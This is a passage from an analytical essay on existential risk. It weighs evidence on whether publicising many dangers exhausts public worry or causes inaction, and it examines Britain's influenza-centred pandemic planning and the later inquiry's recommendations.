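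In the American sample, people who worried more about Covid-19 also worried much more about climate change, even after the researchers controlled for party and ideology. This is weaker evidence against a finite pool of worry than it seems, because some people may have larger pools than others. Suppose an anxious person has ten units of worry, a calm person has four, and each divides them equally between two threats. The anxious person worries more about both, but neither could worry more about one without worrying less about the other. A better test is whether the same person's worries rise and fall together. Sisco and colleagues report that people whose worry about Covid-19 had increased also tended to worry more about climate change.

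Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 British people in April 2019 and June 2020, after three months of lockdown. On three of four questions about how serious climate change is, the average answer did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", it fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. People became very slightly more convinced that climate change is real and that humans cause it. In June 2020, 55% thought climate change was a bigger threat to the world's future than Covid-19, and 33% thought the reverse.

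During those 14 months there were also school strikes, wildfires in Australia and a legal commitment by the British government to cut net emissions to zero by 2050. These events could have raised concern about climate change and hidden a drop caused by the pandemic. Evensen and colleagues doubt this, because people who had heard of such events did not change their views more than people who had not. They also asked how serious people believe climate change is, and people can worry less about a danger while still believing it is serious.

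Studies elsewhere report both falls and rises in concern, but the falls are small. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite a slight decline in climate concern in Norway and a rise across several European countries. *Environmental preferences and COVID 19* (2023) reports that concern about climate and the environment in Germany did not weaken during the pandemic and was stronger for some time.

Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change has become a permanent worry for many people in Britain. Earlier research, done after the 2008 recession, had found that economic trouble reduced concern about it. On this view, an established worry is hard to displace, but worry about less familiar dangers, such as engineered pandemics, may be easier to displace. Pinker fears roughly the opposite, that newer dangers will draw concern away from older ones.

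### What tweets can and cannot measure

By contrast, the political scientists Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh see support for a finite pool of worry in nearly 19 million tweets. Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022) reports that tweets mentioning climate change fell from about 8 million in 2019 to 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million in 2021, although Twitter had more users in 2021. When Covid-19 cases and deaths rose, people tweeted less about climate change, and their tweets about it contained less fear and anger.

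The fall in numbers is good evidence that attention to climate change declined, and other data show the same decline. Evensen and colleagues found that the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% to 0.064%. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) examined every link that Americans shared on Facebook between August 2019 and December 2020. Sharing of climate content fell by 80% as the virus spread in spring 2020. It recovered briefly that autumn during record wildfires and droughts, then dropped again.

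The emotional tone of the tweets is harder to interpret, because the mix of people tweeting about the climate may have changed. Suppose half of all climate tweets come from anxious members of the public and half from scientists and officials who write calmly. If the anxious people start tweeting about Covid-19 instead, the average climate tweet becomes calmer even though nobody worries less about the climate.

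A follow-up study, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), covers nearly 24 million posts from 2018 to 2022 and measures emotion with three word lists. It again finds less fear and anxiety in climate tweets when Covid-19 surged, though the link was weaker in 2021 and 2022 than in 2020. According to the study, surveys tend to support the rival view.

Tweets and surveys may both be accurate. Asking people in a survey how worried they are about climate change reminds them of it, while a tweet shows what was on someone's mind without a reminder. People may have kept their concern throughout the pandemic but felt it less often. Concern that appears only when a pollster asks about it is less useful to someone trying to raise money or win votes than concern that people act on unprompted.

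### Climate concern in wartime Ukraine

Błaszczyk and Dyczek studied people under much greater strain. In September and October 2023, interviewers telephoned 2,014 adults in Ukraine and asked them to rate, from 0 to 10, how much the war had changed their lives. They also asked how worried people were about suffering extreme weather linked to climate change within three years. If people have a finite pool of worry, those whose lives had changed most should have been the least worried about extreme weather.

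The result was the opposite. Just over half of respondents said the war had changed their lives completely, and about 56% of them were highly concerned about the weather, compared with 44% of those least affected by the war. After adjusting for age, sex and region, their odds of high rather than low concern were 2.35 times those of the least affected group. But concern did not rise steadily with the war's effect on people's lives. Only 40% of those who reported a large but not total change were highly concerned, and after the same adjustments they did not differ significantly from the least affected.

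The survey was conducted only once and has no answers from before the war, so it cannot show that the war changed anyone's mind. People who choose the top of one scale may tend to choose the top of another. Respondents may also have been thinking of environmental damage from the war, such as the flood after the destruction of the Kakhovka dam. In contrast, *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of young people's mental health, cites research in which climate worry fell during armed conflicts, and calls the evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed.

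### Disaster relief on busy news days

Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, asked whether foreign disasters get less American aid when other stories fill the news. They begin with two storms in India. One killed 250 people when there was little other news, appeared on American television and led to relief two days later. The other killed 278 people on the day of a school shooting near Atlanta. The networks did not cover that storm, and the American government sent no aid.

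Worse disasters get both more news coverage and more help, so simply comparing disasters that did and did not make the news would be misleading. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore looked at how much other news there was, which is unrelated to how badly a disaster has hurt people abroad. They examined 5,212 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. The networks covered about 10% of them, and the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance helped in 19%.

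| Competing news | Fall in chance of coverage | Fall in chance of relief |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 more minutes for the day's top three stories | 4 percentage points | 3 percentage points |
| The Olympic Games | 5 percentage points | 6 percentage points |

These effects are large, given that only one disaster in five gets relief. For disasters that make the news only when little else is happening, Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that coverage raises the chance of relief by around 70 percentage points, with a wide margin of error. The average effect across all disasters is probably no more than 16 points, because the worst disasters get relief with or without coverage and many small ones never get it.

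The networks also favour sudden events. A drought has to kill 40,000 people to have the same chance of coverage as a volcanic eruption that kills one. But disasters do not always compete for coverage. The networks were about 7% more likely to cover a disaster if they had reported one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days. Covid-19 similarly drew attention to unemployment.

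The Olympics displace other news from airtime, not other worries from people's minds, and relief decisions follow airtime. The finding may not apply to prevention, since relief responds to an event that has already happened. It does suggest that competition from other news matters most when officials are undecided about a danger, as they are about many existential risks.

### Gifts after tornadoes

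Private donors appear to be more flexible. In *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, Deryugina and Marx (2020) used American tax records from 2002 to 2017, a period with 327 deadly tornadoes. They looked at households in the same state as a tornado but more than 20 miles from its path, which had suffered no damage themselves. Together, these households gave about $2 million more for each person killed.

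This money might still have come partly from other causes, so Deryugina and Marx also examined what charities received. Charities within 20 miles of a tornado's path took in over $1 million more per death, and those farther away in the same state showed no loss. In an earlier version of the paper, the statistical margin ruled out that more than 16% of the new giving had come at the expense of other charities. The tax records cover only the roughly 30% of households that itemise their deductions, but these households account for about 84% of what individuals give.

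Scharf and colleagues found much the same in Britain, where donors to six appeals for foreign disasters did not cut their other giving. In laboratory experiments, participants who give more to one cause often give less to others, perhaps because they are dividing a small sum the experimenter has just given them.

There is also evidence that disasters divert donations from politics. Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues (2020), in *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?*, found that gifts to the American Red Cross rose by 34.9% in the six weeks after a foreign natural disaster, while political donations fell by 18.8%. Deryugina and Marx could not have detected such a drop because they counted only gifts to charities. The drop matters for existential risk because treaties and regulations depend on politics. But donors may have given less to politicians because news of the disaster distracted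 them from the election, rather than because they had less money to give.

### Attention, worry and money

Attention is the part of Pinker's budget that clearly runs short. Researchers who disagree about worry agree that climate change lost attention to Covid-19, and the relief data show that people can get less help when attention shifts away from them. But Covid-19, one of the greatest crises in living memory, reduced most people's worry about climate change by little or nothing, so a few articles about nanobots are unlikely to reduce it. Whether funding one cause reduces the money for another depends on who holds the money. Households and growing funders such as Coefficient Giving can give more in total, but an agency with a fixed budget can't.

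Pinker may still be right about exotic dangers. He thinks far-fetched scenarios make real ones seem less serious by association, and Covid-19 was not far-fetched. None of these studies tested his claim directly. A direct test would show some people a list of threats that includes nuclear war and pandemics, show others the same list with killer robots and black holes from particle colliders added, and ask both groups how much they would spend on arms control. On present evidence, someone who publicises a new danger has little reason to fear using up the public's worry, but good reason to ask which story or hearing it will replace.

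## Evidence on whether a long list of dangers leads to inaction

People can stay worried about many dangers and still do nothing about any of them. Critics of long lists tend to confuse three ways this could happen. One is fatalism, where people conclude that effort is pointless because if the first catastrophe doesn't finish humanity, the next one will. Another is overload, where people want to help but face so many causes that they choose none. The third is diffusion, where everyone is mildly concerned about all the dangers without anyone being responsible for a particular one. All three are claims about behaviour, whereas the philosophers' charge of paralysis concerns what a precautionary rule logically requires.

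These causes of inaction also have different remedies. A donor overwhelmed by choices needs fewer options, but a shorter list doesn't help a fatalist who thinks one danger is enough to doom us. When people assume someone else will act, the remedy is to make a specific person responsible.

### Pinker and the 2013 survey

Pinker calls fatalism the greatest danger of apocalyptic thinking. He asks why people would give up the convenience of fossil fuels, or press governments to rethink their nuclear weapons, if humanity is "screwed". His evidence is a line from the *New York Times* and a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. He reports that most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century also agreed that the future looks so grim that people must concentrate on looking after themselves and their loved ones.

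*Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses* (Randle and Eckersley, 2015) reports an online survey of 2,073 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, with quotas for age, sex and region. About 54% of participants put the chance that "our existing way of life will end" in the next 100 years at 50% or more, and 24% put the chance that humans will be wiped out that high. Participants also rated six statements about the future and could agree with as many as they liked. The table gives the percentage who agreed with each statement, for five of the six.

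| Statement | End of way of life: under 50% | End of way of life: 50% or more | Extinction: under 50% | Extinction: 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The future is grim, so look after ourselves and those we love | 42 | 52 | 44 | 60 |
| Enjoy life now and don't worry about the world's future | 35 | 33 | 32 | 38 |
| We need to transform our worldview and way of life | 77 | 79 | 78 | 77 |
| Hope rests with a growing global movement | 70 | 66 | 69 | 65 |
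| We face a final conflict between good and evil | 27 | 44 | 29 | 58 |

The majority Pinker cites is the 52% of pessimists in the top row. He leaves out that 42% of the less pessimistic respondents also agreed, and that 79% of the pessimists wanted to transform our way of life. Because 52% and 79% add up to 131%, at least 31% of the pessimists must have agreed with both statements, so many people apparently see no conflict between looking after their families and wanting the world to change. Only a third of the pessimists agreed with the statement about enjoying life now, the closest to Pinker's "eat, drink and be merry", which is a slightly smaller share than among the other respondents.

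People who expected extinction fit his argument better, because they were more likely to agree with both of the inward-looking statements. But they wanted change about as often as other people did, and they tended to be more concerned about a list of 23 global problems, from water shortages to terrorism, whereas a real fatalist would presumably have stopped caring. The widest gap in the table is for the final conflict between good and evil, which suggests that some respondents expected the end for religious reasons rather than because they had read about dangers such as nanobots.

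None of this measures behaviour. People can agree that we need to transform our way of life without doing anything about it, and Randle and Eckersley consider whether some agreed because the statement sounded good. The survey questions were also about how great the danger is, not how many dangers there are, so the answers can't show how a longer list would affect what people do.

### Warnings and despair

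Pinker's other piece of evidence, the line about humanity being screwed, has held up less well. Torres (2019), in *Steven Pinker's fake enlightenment*, traced it to Kai Bird's review of a book on nuclear weapons, where it referred only to the nuclear danger. Bird confirmed to Torres that he had not meant that Armageddon is inevitable, though he does think someone will probably use nuclear weapons again.

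Torres's *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* argues that a warning is not a declaration that all is lost. A doctor who warns a patient of a 50% chance of dying unless he changes his habits is trying to get him to change them. Alarm about the ozone layer led to the 1987 Montreal Protocol, the treaty that averted the disaster.

That fairly describes what the people giving warnings intend, but frightened listeners may still conclude that catastrophe is inevitable. Pinker's own examples would seem to me a bigger problem for him if fatalism were his only complaint, because they show fear leading to action. He says that fear of a mythical "missile gap" set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, that fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons served to justify the 2003 invasion, and that the world spent $100 billion on the Y2K computer bug.

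 He offers these as costly overreactions, which they may have been, but in each case frightened people did too much, not too little.

Other extinction risks reduce the value of removing any one danger, but at ordinary estimates they don't reduce it enough to justify fatalism. Nine other risks of 5% each, for example, reduce it by only a little over a third.

### Tests of gloomy messages

Experiments on climate messages come closer to measuring how gloom affects behaviour. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The intervention designed to provoke negative emotions increased willingness to share climate information the most, by 12.1%. But none of the 11 got people to do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees, and several made them do less.

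*Experimental evidence on the role of framing, difficulty and domain-similarity* compares doom-and-gloom arguments with neutral information. The gloomy arguments did not make people more willing to take on a picture-sorting task, the study's measure of environmental effort. When the researchers pooled all their studies, the gloomy arguments made people slightly less willing. This small effect is the most direct support for Pinker among these experiments.

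*Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents* reports a randomised trial with 932 adolescents. Positive videos improved answers to six of 11 questions about hope, but changes in what the adolescents intended to do were not statistically significant. The trial therefore gives little sign that restoring hope leads people to act, which it should do if gloom stops people acting by taking away their hope.

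Some people resent gloomy messages. O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026), in *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, showed 521 British adults a simulated social media feed with both doom-laden and ordinary climate headlines. The control group rated the doom headlines 4.4 out of 7 for manipulativeness and the ordinary ones 3.3. For each extra point people gave the doom headlines, how often they intended to act to cut their own emissions was 0.13 lower on a five-point scale. O'Boyle and colleagues conclude that campaigners should reconsider doom-laden messages. But everyone in the study saw doom headlines, so their intentions can't be compared with those of people who saw none. People who never meant to cut their emissions may also be quicker to call a headline manipulative.

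Committed supporters may respond differently. SciComm Bites' *Climate Doom Sometimes Works* describes a 2024 study by Hart, Soroka and Hiaeshutter-Rice of emails from the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group. Emails with a more negative tone got more opens and clicks. But clicking takes little effort, and people on a campaign's mailing list are not typical of the public.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report the main test of messages about AI in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn from 18, and asked which was most compelling and which was least. Messages about jobs ranked first, and messages about children also did well. Existential risk ranked last of six themes, behind inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

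This method ranks messages against one another without a control group that saw no message, so it doesn't show whether any given message, first or last, moves people to act. Trippenbach and colleagues report a reason to doubt their top-ranked message. People in focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The test can help a campaigner choose a leaflet, but it doesn't show that talk of extinction makes people give up.

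Participants at the Harvard event on AI risk were both alarmed and supportive of action. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that their median estimate of the risk was 70% afterwards, and that 96% of the 89 participants agreed that reducing it should be a global priority. Among newcomers, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. However, the participants had chosen to attend, and their support for making the risk a priority doesn't show that they would work on it.

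People who work on such problems show signs of strain more often than of giving up. *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* (Rodriguez, 2026) discusses a survey of about 80 people in existential risk, animal welfare and similar fields. About 29% reported hopelessness or depression, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving, but the most common complaint, from 68%, was difficulty switching off from work. Some respondents said that starting concrete work had made them less anxious. The survey probably understates fatalism because it would miss anyone who had already despaired and left.

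Almost all this research concerns a single danger. It tests how people react to grimmer messages, whereas Pinker's objection is also about how many dangers they hear about.

### Too many options

The best-known evidence for choice overload is a 2000 study by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper. They reported that 30% of shoppers who stopped at a display of six jams bought a jar, compared with 3% of those who stopped at a display of 24. The larger display attracted more passers-by (60% against 40%), but only about two of every 100 people who walked past it bought jam, compared with about 12 of every 100 who walked past the smaller one.

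Later experiments often failed to find choice overload. In 2010 Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined 50 experiments with 5,036 participants and found an average effect of almost zero, but results varied widely and some experiments did find overload. In 2015 Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman analysed 99 results from 7,202 people and found that overload was more likely when the options were hard to compare, when the task was difficult, when people didn't know what they wanted, and when they had to make a choice rather than just browse.

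Someone choosing among catastrophes meets most of these conditions. Few people have a settled view on whether they would rather prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, and the dangers differ in probability, severity and cost. A new donor looking at a list of 20 existential risks could therefore well decide not to give at all.

The comparison with shopping has limits. A shopper who walks away from the jam loses nothing and can come back tomorrow. Most citizens are asked to sign one petition or support one bill, not to choose from a list of catastrophes. The comparison is even weaker for officials and foundations, because dividing the money is their job and they have staff to compare the options. The people who spread money too evenly in Elga and colleagues' experiments couldn't opt out, but their behavior suggests that those who must choose will tend to give every danger some money.

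### Giving when the need is too large

Choosing among charities is more like choosing among dangers than choosing among jams is. Emre Soyer and Robin Hogarth (2011) asked people how much of a €50 lottery prize they would give to charities, and varied the number of charities listed. People offered more in total when the list was longer, though the increase shrank with each added charity. This is the opposite of choice overload, at least for familiar charities and money that people had not yet won.

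People seem to be discouraged by need they can't meet. David Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked in 1997 how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. When a disease threatened 15,000 people, the median answer was 9,000. When it threatened 290,000, the median was 100,000, about 11 times as many, because people were judging the grant by the share of the problem it solved. Daniel Västfjäll and colleagues later found that helping one child feels less rewarding to people who have just thought about other children they can't help.

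It is less certain whether such feelings reduce actual gifts. In an experiment that Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic published in 2007, people who read about one hungry girl in Mali gave an average of $2.38 out of $5, while those who also read statistics on millions of others gave $1.43. But Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 1,000 people and found no such difference. A meta-analysis of wider research on single, identified victims found an average correlation with helping of only 0.05.

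With catastrophes, a donor who could help prevent a pandemic might feel that their contribution is too small to matter compared with the dangers of nuclear war, AI and asteroids. The grant experiment makes that plausible. It also suggests a simple remedy, which is to describe what a project does about the danger it addresses and leave the other 19 out of the appeal.

### Bystanders and specialists

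Research on emergencies gives the clearest evidence that people do less when others could act. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard another person having what sounded like a seizure, over an intercom. Of those who thought nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before it ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear. Later studies found the same effect on average, but it was weaker when the emergency was dangerous.

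A victim may be no worse off when several people are present. If five people each have an independent 31% chance of going for help, the chance that at least one of them does is 84%. Richard Philpot and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in three countries and found that at least one bystander stepped in during about nine in ten of them.

Preventing a catastrophe is harder than reporting an emergency, because one phone call isn't enough and the volunteers may all choose the same danger. Suppose ten people each choose one of ten dangers at random. Each danger then has a 35% chance of being chosen by nobody, so on average three or four go uncovered. If the ten people agree on who takes which one, every danger is covered with no extra effort.

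A society can work on a long list of dangers without most people having to keep the whole list in mind, because each person or agency can specialise in one. Hospitals similarly treat hundreds of diseases without asking every doctor to learn them all. Specialising also leaves more time for useful work. If it takes two years to master a danger, someone who tries to master ten spends half of a 40-year career learning, while a specialist has 38 years left. Torres makes a related point in a critique of Pinker, asking whether Pinker means that specialists or the general public should think less about existential risk.

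Specialisation requires a clear owner for each danger, with the means to act on it. Asteroids are a fairly good example. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, and it did so in about 2011, slightly late. In 2005 Congress told it to find 90% of those over 140 metres by 2020, but by then it had found fewer than half, largely because it lacked a suitable telescope. A danger can seem to be covered even though its owner doesn't have enough money to deal with it.

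Someone also has to oversee all the dangers together, because specialists are badly placed to judge how much attention their own danger deserves compared with the others, and each may assume that a problem spanning two fields is someone else's responsibility. In January 2000 the CIA learned that a suspected al-Qaeda member had an American visa, but it did not put him on a watchlist until August 2001. He was one of the hijackers on 11 September. Responsibility for nuclear winter would be split more widely, since defence ministries plan for the war and agriculture ministries for the harvest.

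No one is responsible for making sure that private funders together cover every danger. When the MacArthur Foundation left nuclear security, no other donor had a duty to fill the gap, and 80,000 Hours could narrow its focus to AI only by trusting that others would cover the rest. The American law on global catastrophic risk does better because it makes named officials responsible for assessing all the dangers together. But an assessment doesn't redirect funding, and an official who finds a neglected danger still needs the authority to assign it to someone.

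### A shorter list or clearer jobs

Diffusion of responsibility has the best evidence, although it comes from studies of bystanders to seizures and street fights. Choice overload occurs under some conditions, which probably apply to a newcomer choosing among catastrophes. Fatalism has the least support. The evidence for it is a ten-point gap in a survey whose pessimists mostly wanted change, and a slight drop in effort in one set of experiments. None of these experiments compared a short list of catastrophes with a long one and then measured what people did, so this ranking could change.

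A shorter list would help with overload, and anyone asking the public for money or votes has good reason to name one danger and one thing to do about it. But if a whole society adopted a shorter list, diffusion of responsibility would get worse, because people probably won't take responsibility for a danger that nobody lists. People are also slow to notice what a list omits, as the experiment with the car that wouldn't start showed. Whoever assigns the work should therefore have the full list, while everyone else can manage with a much shorter one.

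## Britain's influenza plan and the case for broad protection

In 2019 Britain had a national list of dangers, a government department responsible for each one, and a reputation as one of the countries best prepared for a pandemic. By June 2023 the official count of British deaths involving Covid-19 had passed 225,000. *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the public inquiry chaired by the retired judge Heather Hallett into what went wrong, found that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" because it had planned for influenza rather than a coronavirus.

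### One worst case for each danger

The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of British ministries, kept the list. Its officials sorted dangers into groups and described each group with a single "reasonable worst-case scenario", a severe but plausible version of the event for others to plan against. They left out very unlikely events. In 2014 and 2016 the cut-off was a one in 20,000 chance within five years, or about 0.1% per century. The superforecasters' estimates for extinction by disease are below that cut-off, although the chance of a lesser outbreak is well above it.

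Infectious disease had two scenarios.

| Assessment | Influenza pandemic: deaths | People falling ill | Other new infection: deaths | People falling ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | half the population | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | half the population | 200 | 2,000 |

The "other new infection" killed one patient in ten in the 2014 and 2019 versions, compared with one in 40 for influenza. The projected death toll was still tiny because the health department modelled the infection on SARS, a coronavirus that infected about 8,100 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003, and assumed that basic contact tracing would stop it. But SARS was easy to spot because few people carried it without symptoms, and the next coronavirus might not be. The expert committee behind the figures had warned that it could not estimate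 the likelihood or impact of anything larger.

Britain had an influenza scenario with 820,000 deaths and another scenario with 200, but none in between. Covid-19 killed about a quarter as many people as in the influenza scenario and over a thousand times as many as in the other.

A single scenario also makes dangers hard to compare. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, officials told him that the yearly chance of an influenza pandemic was 3% and that the reasonable worst case was 750,000 deaths. Multiplying the two gives 22,500 expected deaths a year. But the 3% came from three pandemics in the twentieth century, which killed about 228,000, 37,500 and 5,000 people in Britain. Multiplying 3% by their average toll gives about 2,700 expected deaths a year. Adjusting for population growth would narrow the gap but not close it. Anyone who used the first figure to rank influenza against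 other dangers would have overestimated its expected deaths several times over.

### What the assumptions led to

Britain's only national pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and concerned influenza. Officials believed they could adapt it to other respiratory diseases, a view they summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". They also thought a new virus would almost certainly spread whatever anyone did. They therefore planned to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks, and gave little thought to preventing them.

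Neither scenario covered mass testing, border screening or large-scale contact tracing. Health officials routinely traced contacts when someone caught a rare and dangerous infection, but nobody had prepared to do it for many thousands of people. The Treasury had no plan for supporting an economy in which people had to stay at home. When Covid-19 arrived, ministers abandoned the strategy and improvised a lockdown.

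The stockpile also had problems. STV News' *Billions of taxpayers' money wasted on PPE failures, Covid inquiry finds* reports that only a third of the masks in England's stockpile were usable and that Scotland had no masks of the highest grade. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Pharmacists having to procure their own pandemic PPE* (2026) adds that planners had not set up the stockpile to supply care homes. Britain then spent £14.9 billion on protective equipment, and nearly two-thirds of that money was wasted. Much of this would have happened in an influenza pandemic too, since expired masks are no better against influenza and care homes would have needed protection just as much.

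### Why influenza was a reasonable favourite

Hallett criticises officials for preparing for influenza to the effective exclusion of everything else, but not for ranking it first. Influenza was the largest predictable risk from any pathogen, and experts throughout the Western world said so at the time. It caused at least five pandemics between 1918 and 2010, while no coronavirus had certainly caused one before 2019 (some researchers suspect one caused the pandemic of 1889). Influenza remains the largest such risk, and in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from module 1 of the Covid inquiry*, the epidemiologist Christophe Fraser pointed to a new strain of bird flu spreading among dairy cows.

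Hallett concluded that a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable, because SARS had appeared in 2002 and another dangerous coronavirus, MERS, had appeared in 2012 and caused a major outbreak in South Korean hospitals in 2015. She rejected the view of several witnesses and government departments that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event beyond reasonable expectation.

This criticism relies partly on hindsight. Scientists know of more than 200 pathogens that pass from animals to people, and they think hundreds of thousands of undescribed viruses could do the same. If one of those had caused the pandemic, the inquiry might have asked why planners overlooked that family instead. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergencies team from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that nobody could plan for everything and that her staff could not have handled many pandemic scenarios. But even without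 guessing the virus, planners could have noticed that their two scenarios differed by a factor of about 4,000 and asked what they would do about an outbreak in between.

Hancock made a different criticism, which matters more for choosing among dangers. He thought that planning to live with a pandemic's effects instead of preventing them was a much bigger mistake than expecting influenza. Hallett points out that he had been in charge of the strategy for 18 months, but his criticism has merit. If a severe influenza had come in 2020, officials would have planned for the right disease and still had no means of stopping it. A longer list of scenarios would not have helped if officials had assumed in every one that the outcome was inevitable.

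Some of the influenza work did carry over:

- The usable masks and other protective equipment went to hospitals, though the stock of influenza antivirals was no help.
- Lawyers built the Coronavirus Act of March 2020 on a draft influenza bill.
- A standing group of scientists who modelled influenza turned to modelling Covid-19.
- Researchers woke up "hibernated" studies, which they had designed after the 2009 swine flu and left ready for the next pandemic.
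- Advice to wash hands, limit contacts and stay at home when ill came straight from the 2011 strategy.

Most of these preparations would be useful in almost any pandemic. The antivirals helped least. They were the preparation most specific to influenza and worked against only one family of viruses.

### What the government had changed by 2026

In *Inquiry Recommendations*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry asked governments to stop relying on single worst cases. It wanted them to consider a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk, pay attention to prevention, and analyse how emergencies combine and what the country can actually do. Hallett also wanted a strategy that covers diseases killing from 0.01% to more than 10% of patients.

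She and the Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the government's method in 2021, thought likelihood should count for less, because it is hard to estimate and unlikely events can still be ruinous. That is sound advice for deciding which scenarios to study, but it works less well for dividing money. An official who ignored likelihood altogether would have no reason to spend more on influenza than on an alien invasion, and would again face the "sea of anxiety" that Nordhaus described.

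The government had already added more general pandemic scenarios in 2022. According to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*, ministers later accepted that planning should not rest on a single scenario. In an update, the UK government (2025) promised to review the method, starting late that year, to see how to make additional scenarios more prominent. Panels of outside experts now challenge the assumptions behind each risk. Officials and the Royal Academy of Engineering have also begun a pilot that starts from the country's capabilities and assesses how they would fare across a broader range of scenarios.

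A new pandemic strategy replaced the 2011 one in March 2026, and ministers committed about £1 billion to it. The UK government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* describes new services for large-scale testing and contact tracing. The strategy calls for tested plans for each of five main routes of transmission, without predicting which disease will come next. The routes are respiratory, oral, through blood or sex, by touch, and through carriers such as mosquitoes.

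Britain has not entirely stopped planning around a single disease. In a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2026), the UK Health Security Agency undertakes to begin developing variations of the reasonable worst case for all routes of transmission, so this work was still at an early stage. Exercise Pegasus, a national rehearsal in autumn 2025, used one imaginary disease, an enterovirus. A minister assured the UK Parliament that its lessons would apply to a range of diseases, which is roughly what officials used to say about influenza. The claim is more believable now because the plans include testing and tracing, but a second exercise with a very different disease would be a better check. The inquiry's *Module 5 'In Brief' summary*, published in July 2026, concluded that the government had started to make progress and had more to do.

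### Prevention, response and resilience

Planning by route of transmission is a step from targeted measures, which work against one kind of catastrophe, towards broad ones, which work against several, including some that nobody has identified. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), by Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg, offers a way to think about broad measures by dividing protection into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone.

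Extinction requires all three to fail, so its probability is a product:

chance of extinction = chance it starts × chance it then spreads worldwide × chance it then kills everyone

If these are 10%, 20% and 5%, the chance of extinction is 0.1%. Halving any one of the three halves that chance, so a funder should look for the one that is cheapest to halve. Because of diminishing returns, that will often be the layer others have neglected. By this standard the 2011 strategy was badly unbalanced. Officials did almost nothing to stop an outbreak from spreading, and the resilience they relied on was weak, since hospitals were running close to capacity and the population's health had stopped improving.

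The second and third factors are conditional on earlier failures, and whatever broke one layer may have weakened the next, so layers protect best when they do not share a weakness. For example, a war that starts because diplomacy has failed will also disrupt the trade that survivors need for food. If that disruption raises the chance of everyone dying from 5% to 20%, the total risk rises fourfold.

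Resilience is the layer that can most easily protect against several dangers at once, because famine is much the same whether soot or volcanic gas has dimmed the sun. The table shows where some broad measures would help.

| Measure | Layer | Helps against | Does little against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace between great powers | Prevention | Nuclear war, biological weapons, reckless races to build AI | Asteroids, supervolcanoes |
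| Genetic monitoring of wastewater | Response | Natural and engineered pandemics | Nuclear war, asteroids |
| Food production without sunlight | Resilience | Nuclear winter, supervolcanoes, asteroids, some crop diseases | Pandemics in humans |
| Protected refuges | Resilience | Pandemics, fallout | Slow climate change, hostile AI |

Early detection can work without a correct guess about the danger. Unlike an influenza test, metagenomic monitoring reads whatever genetic material is in a sample, so it can detect a pathogen that nobody was looking for. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* (2026) describes trials of such monitoring in wastewater and hospitals, along with a "Biothreats Radar" that collects reports of biological incidents. But a warning is only useful if someone can act on it. Britain had several weeks' notice of Covid-19 from China but lacked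 the means to test and trace at scale.

Refuges are places where a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild, such as a remote island or a stocked underground shelter. In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, Nick Beckstead (2015) was sceptical of them. Submarine crews, isolated peoples and government bunkers already give humanity some protection, so a purpose-built refuge would matter only in the narrow range of catastrophes that killed everyone else and spared its occupants. That range is widest for pandemics, because a group with no outside contact can outlast a disease that needs human hosts.

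Stronger institutions could help with every danger in the table, but their effect is the hardest to measure. The British case shows one way they might help. Officials recorded in November 2018 that the influenza strategy needed a "refresh", recorded it again a year later, and had still not refreshed it when Covid-19 arrived. Hallett recommends reviewing such plans every three years and using "red teams" of outsiders to challenge their assumptions. Neither costs much. A red team could have asked what would happen if a new infection caused more than 200 deaths, even without predicting Covid-19.

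### Food without sunlight

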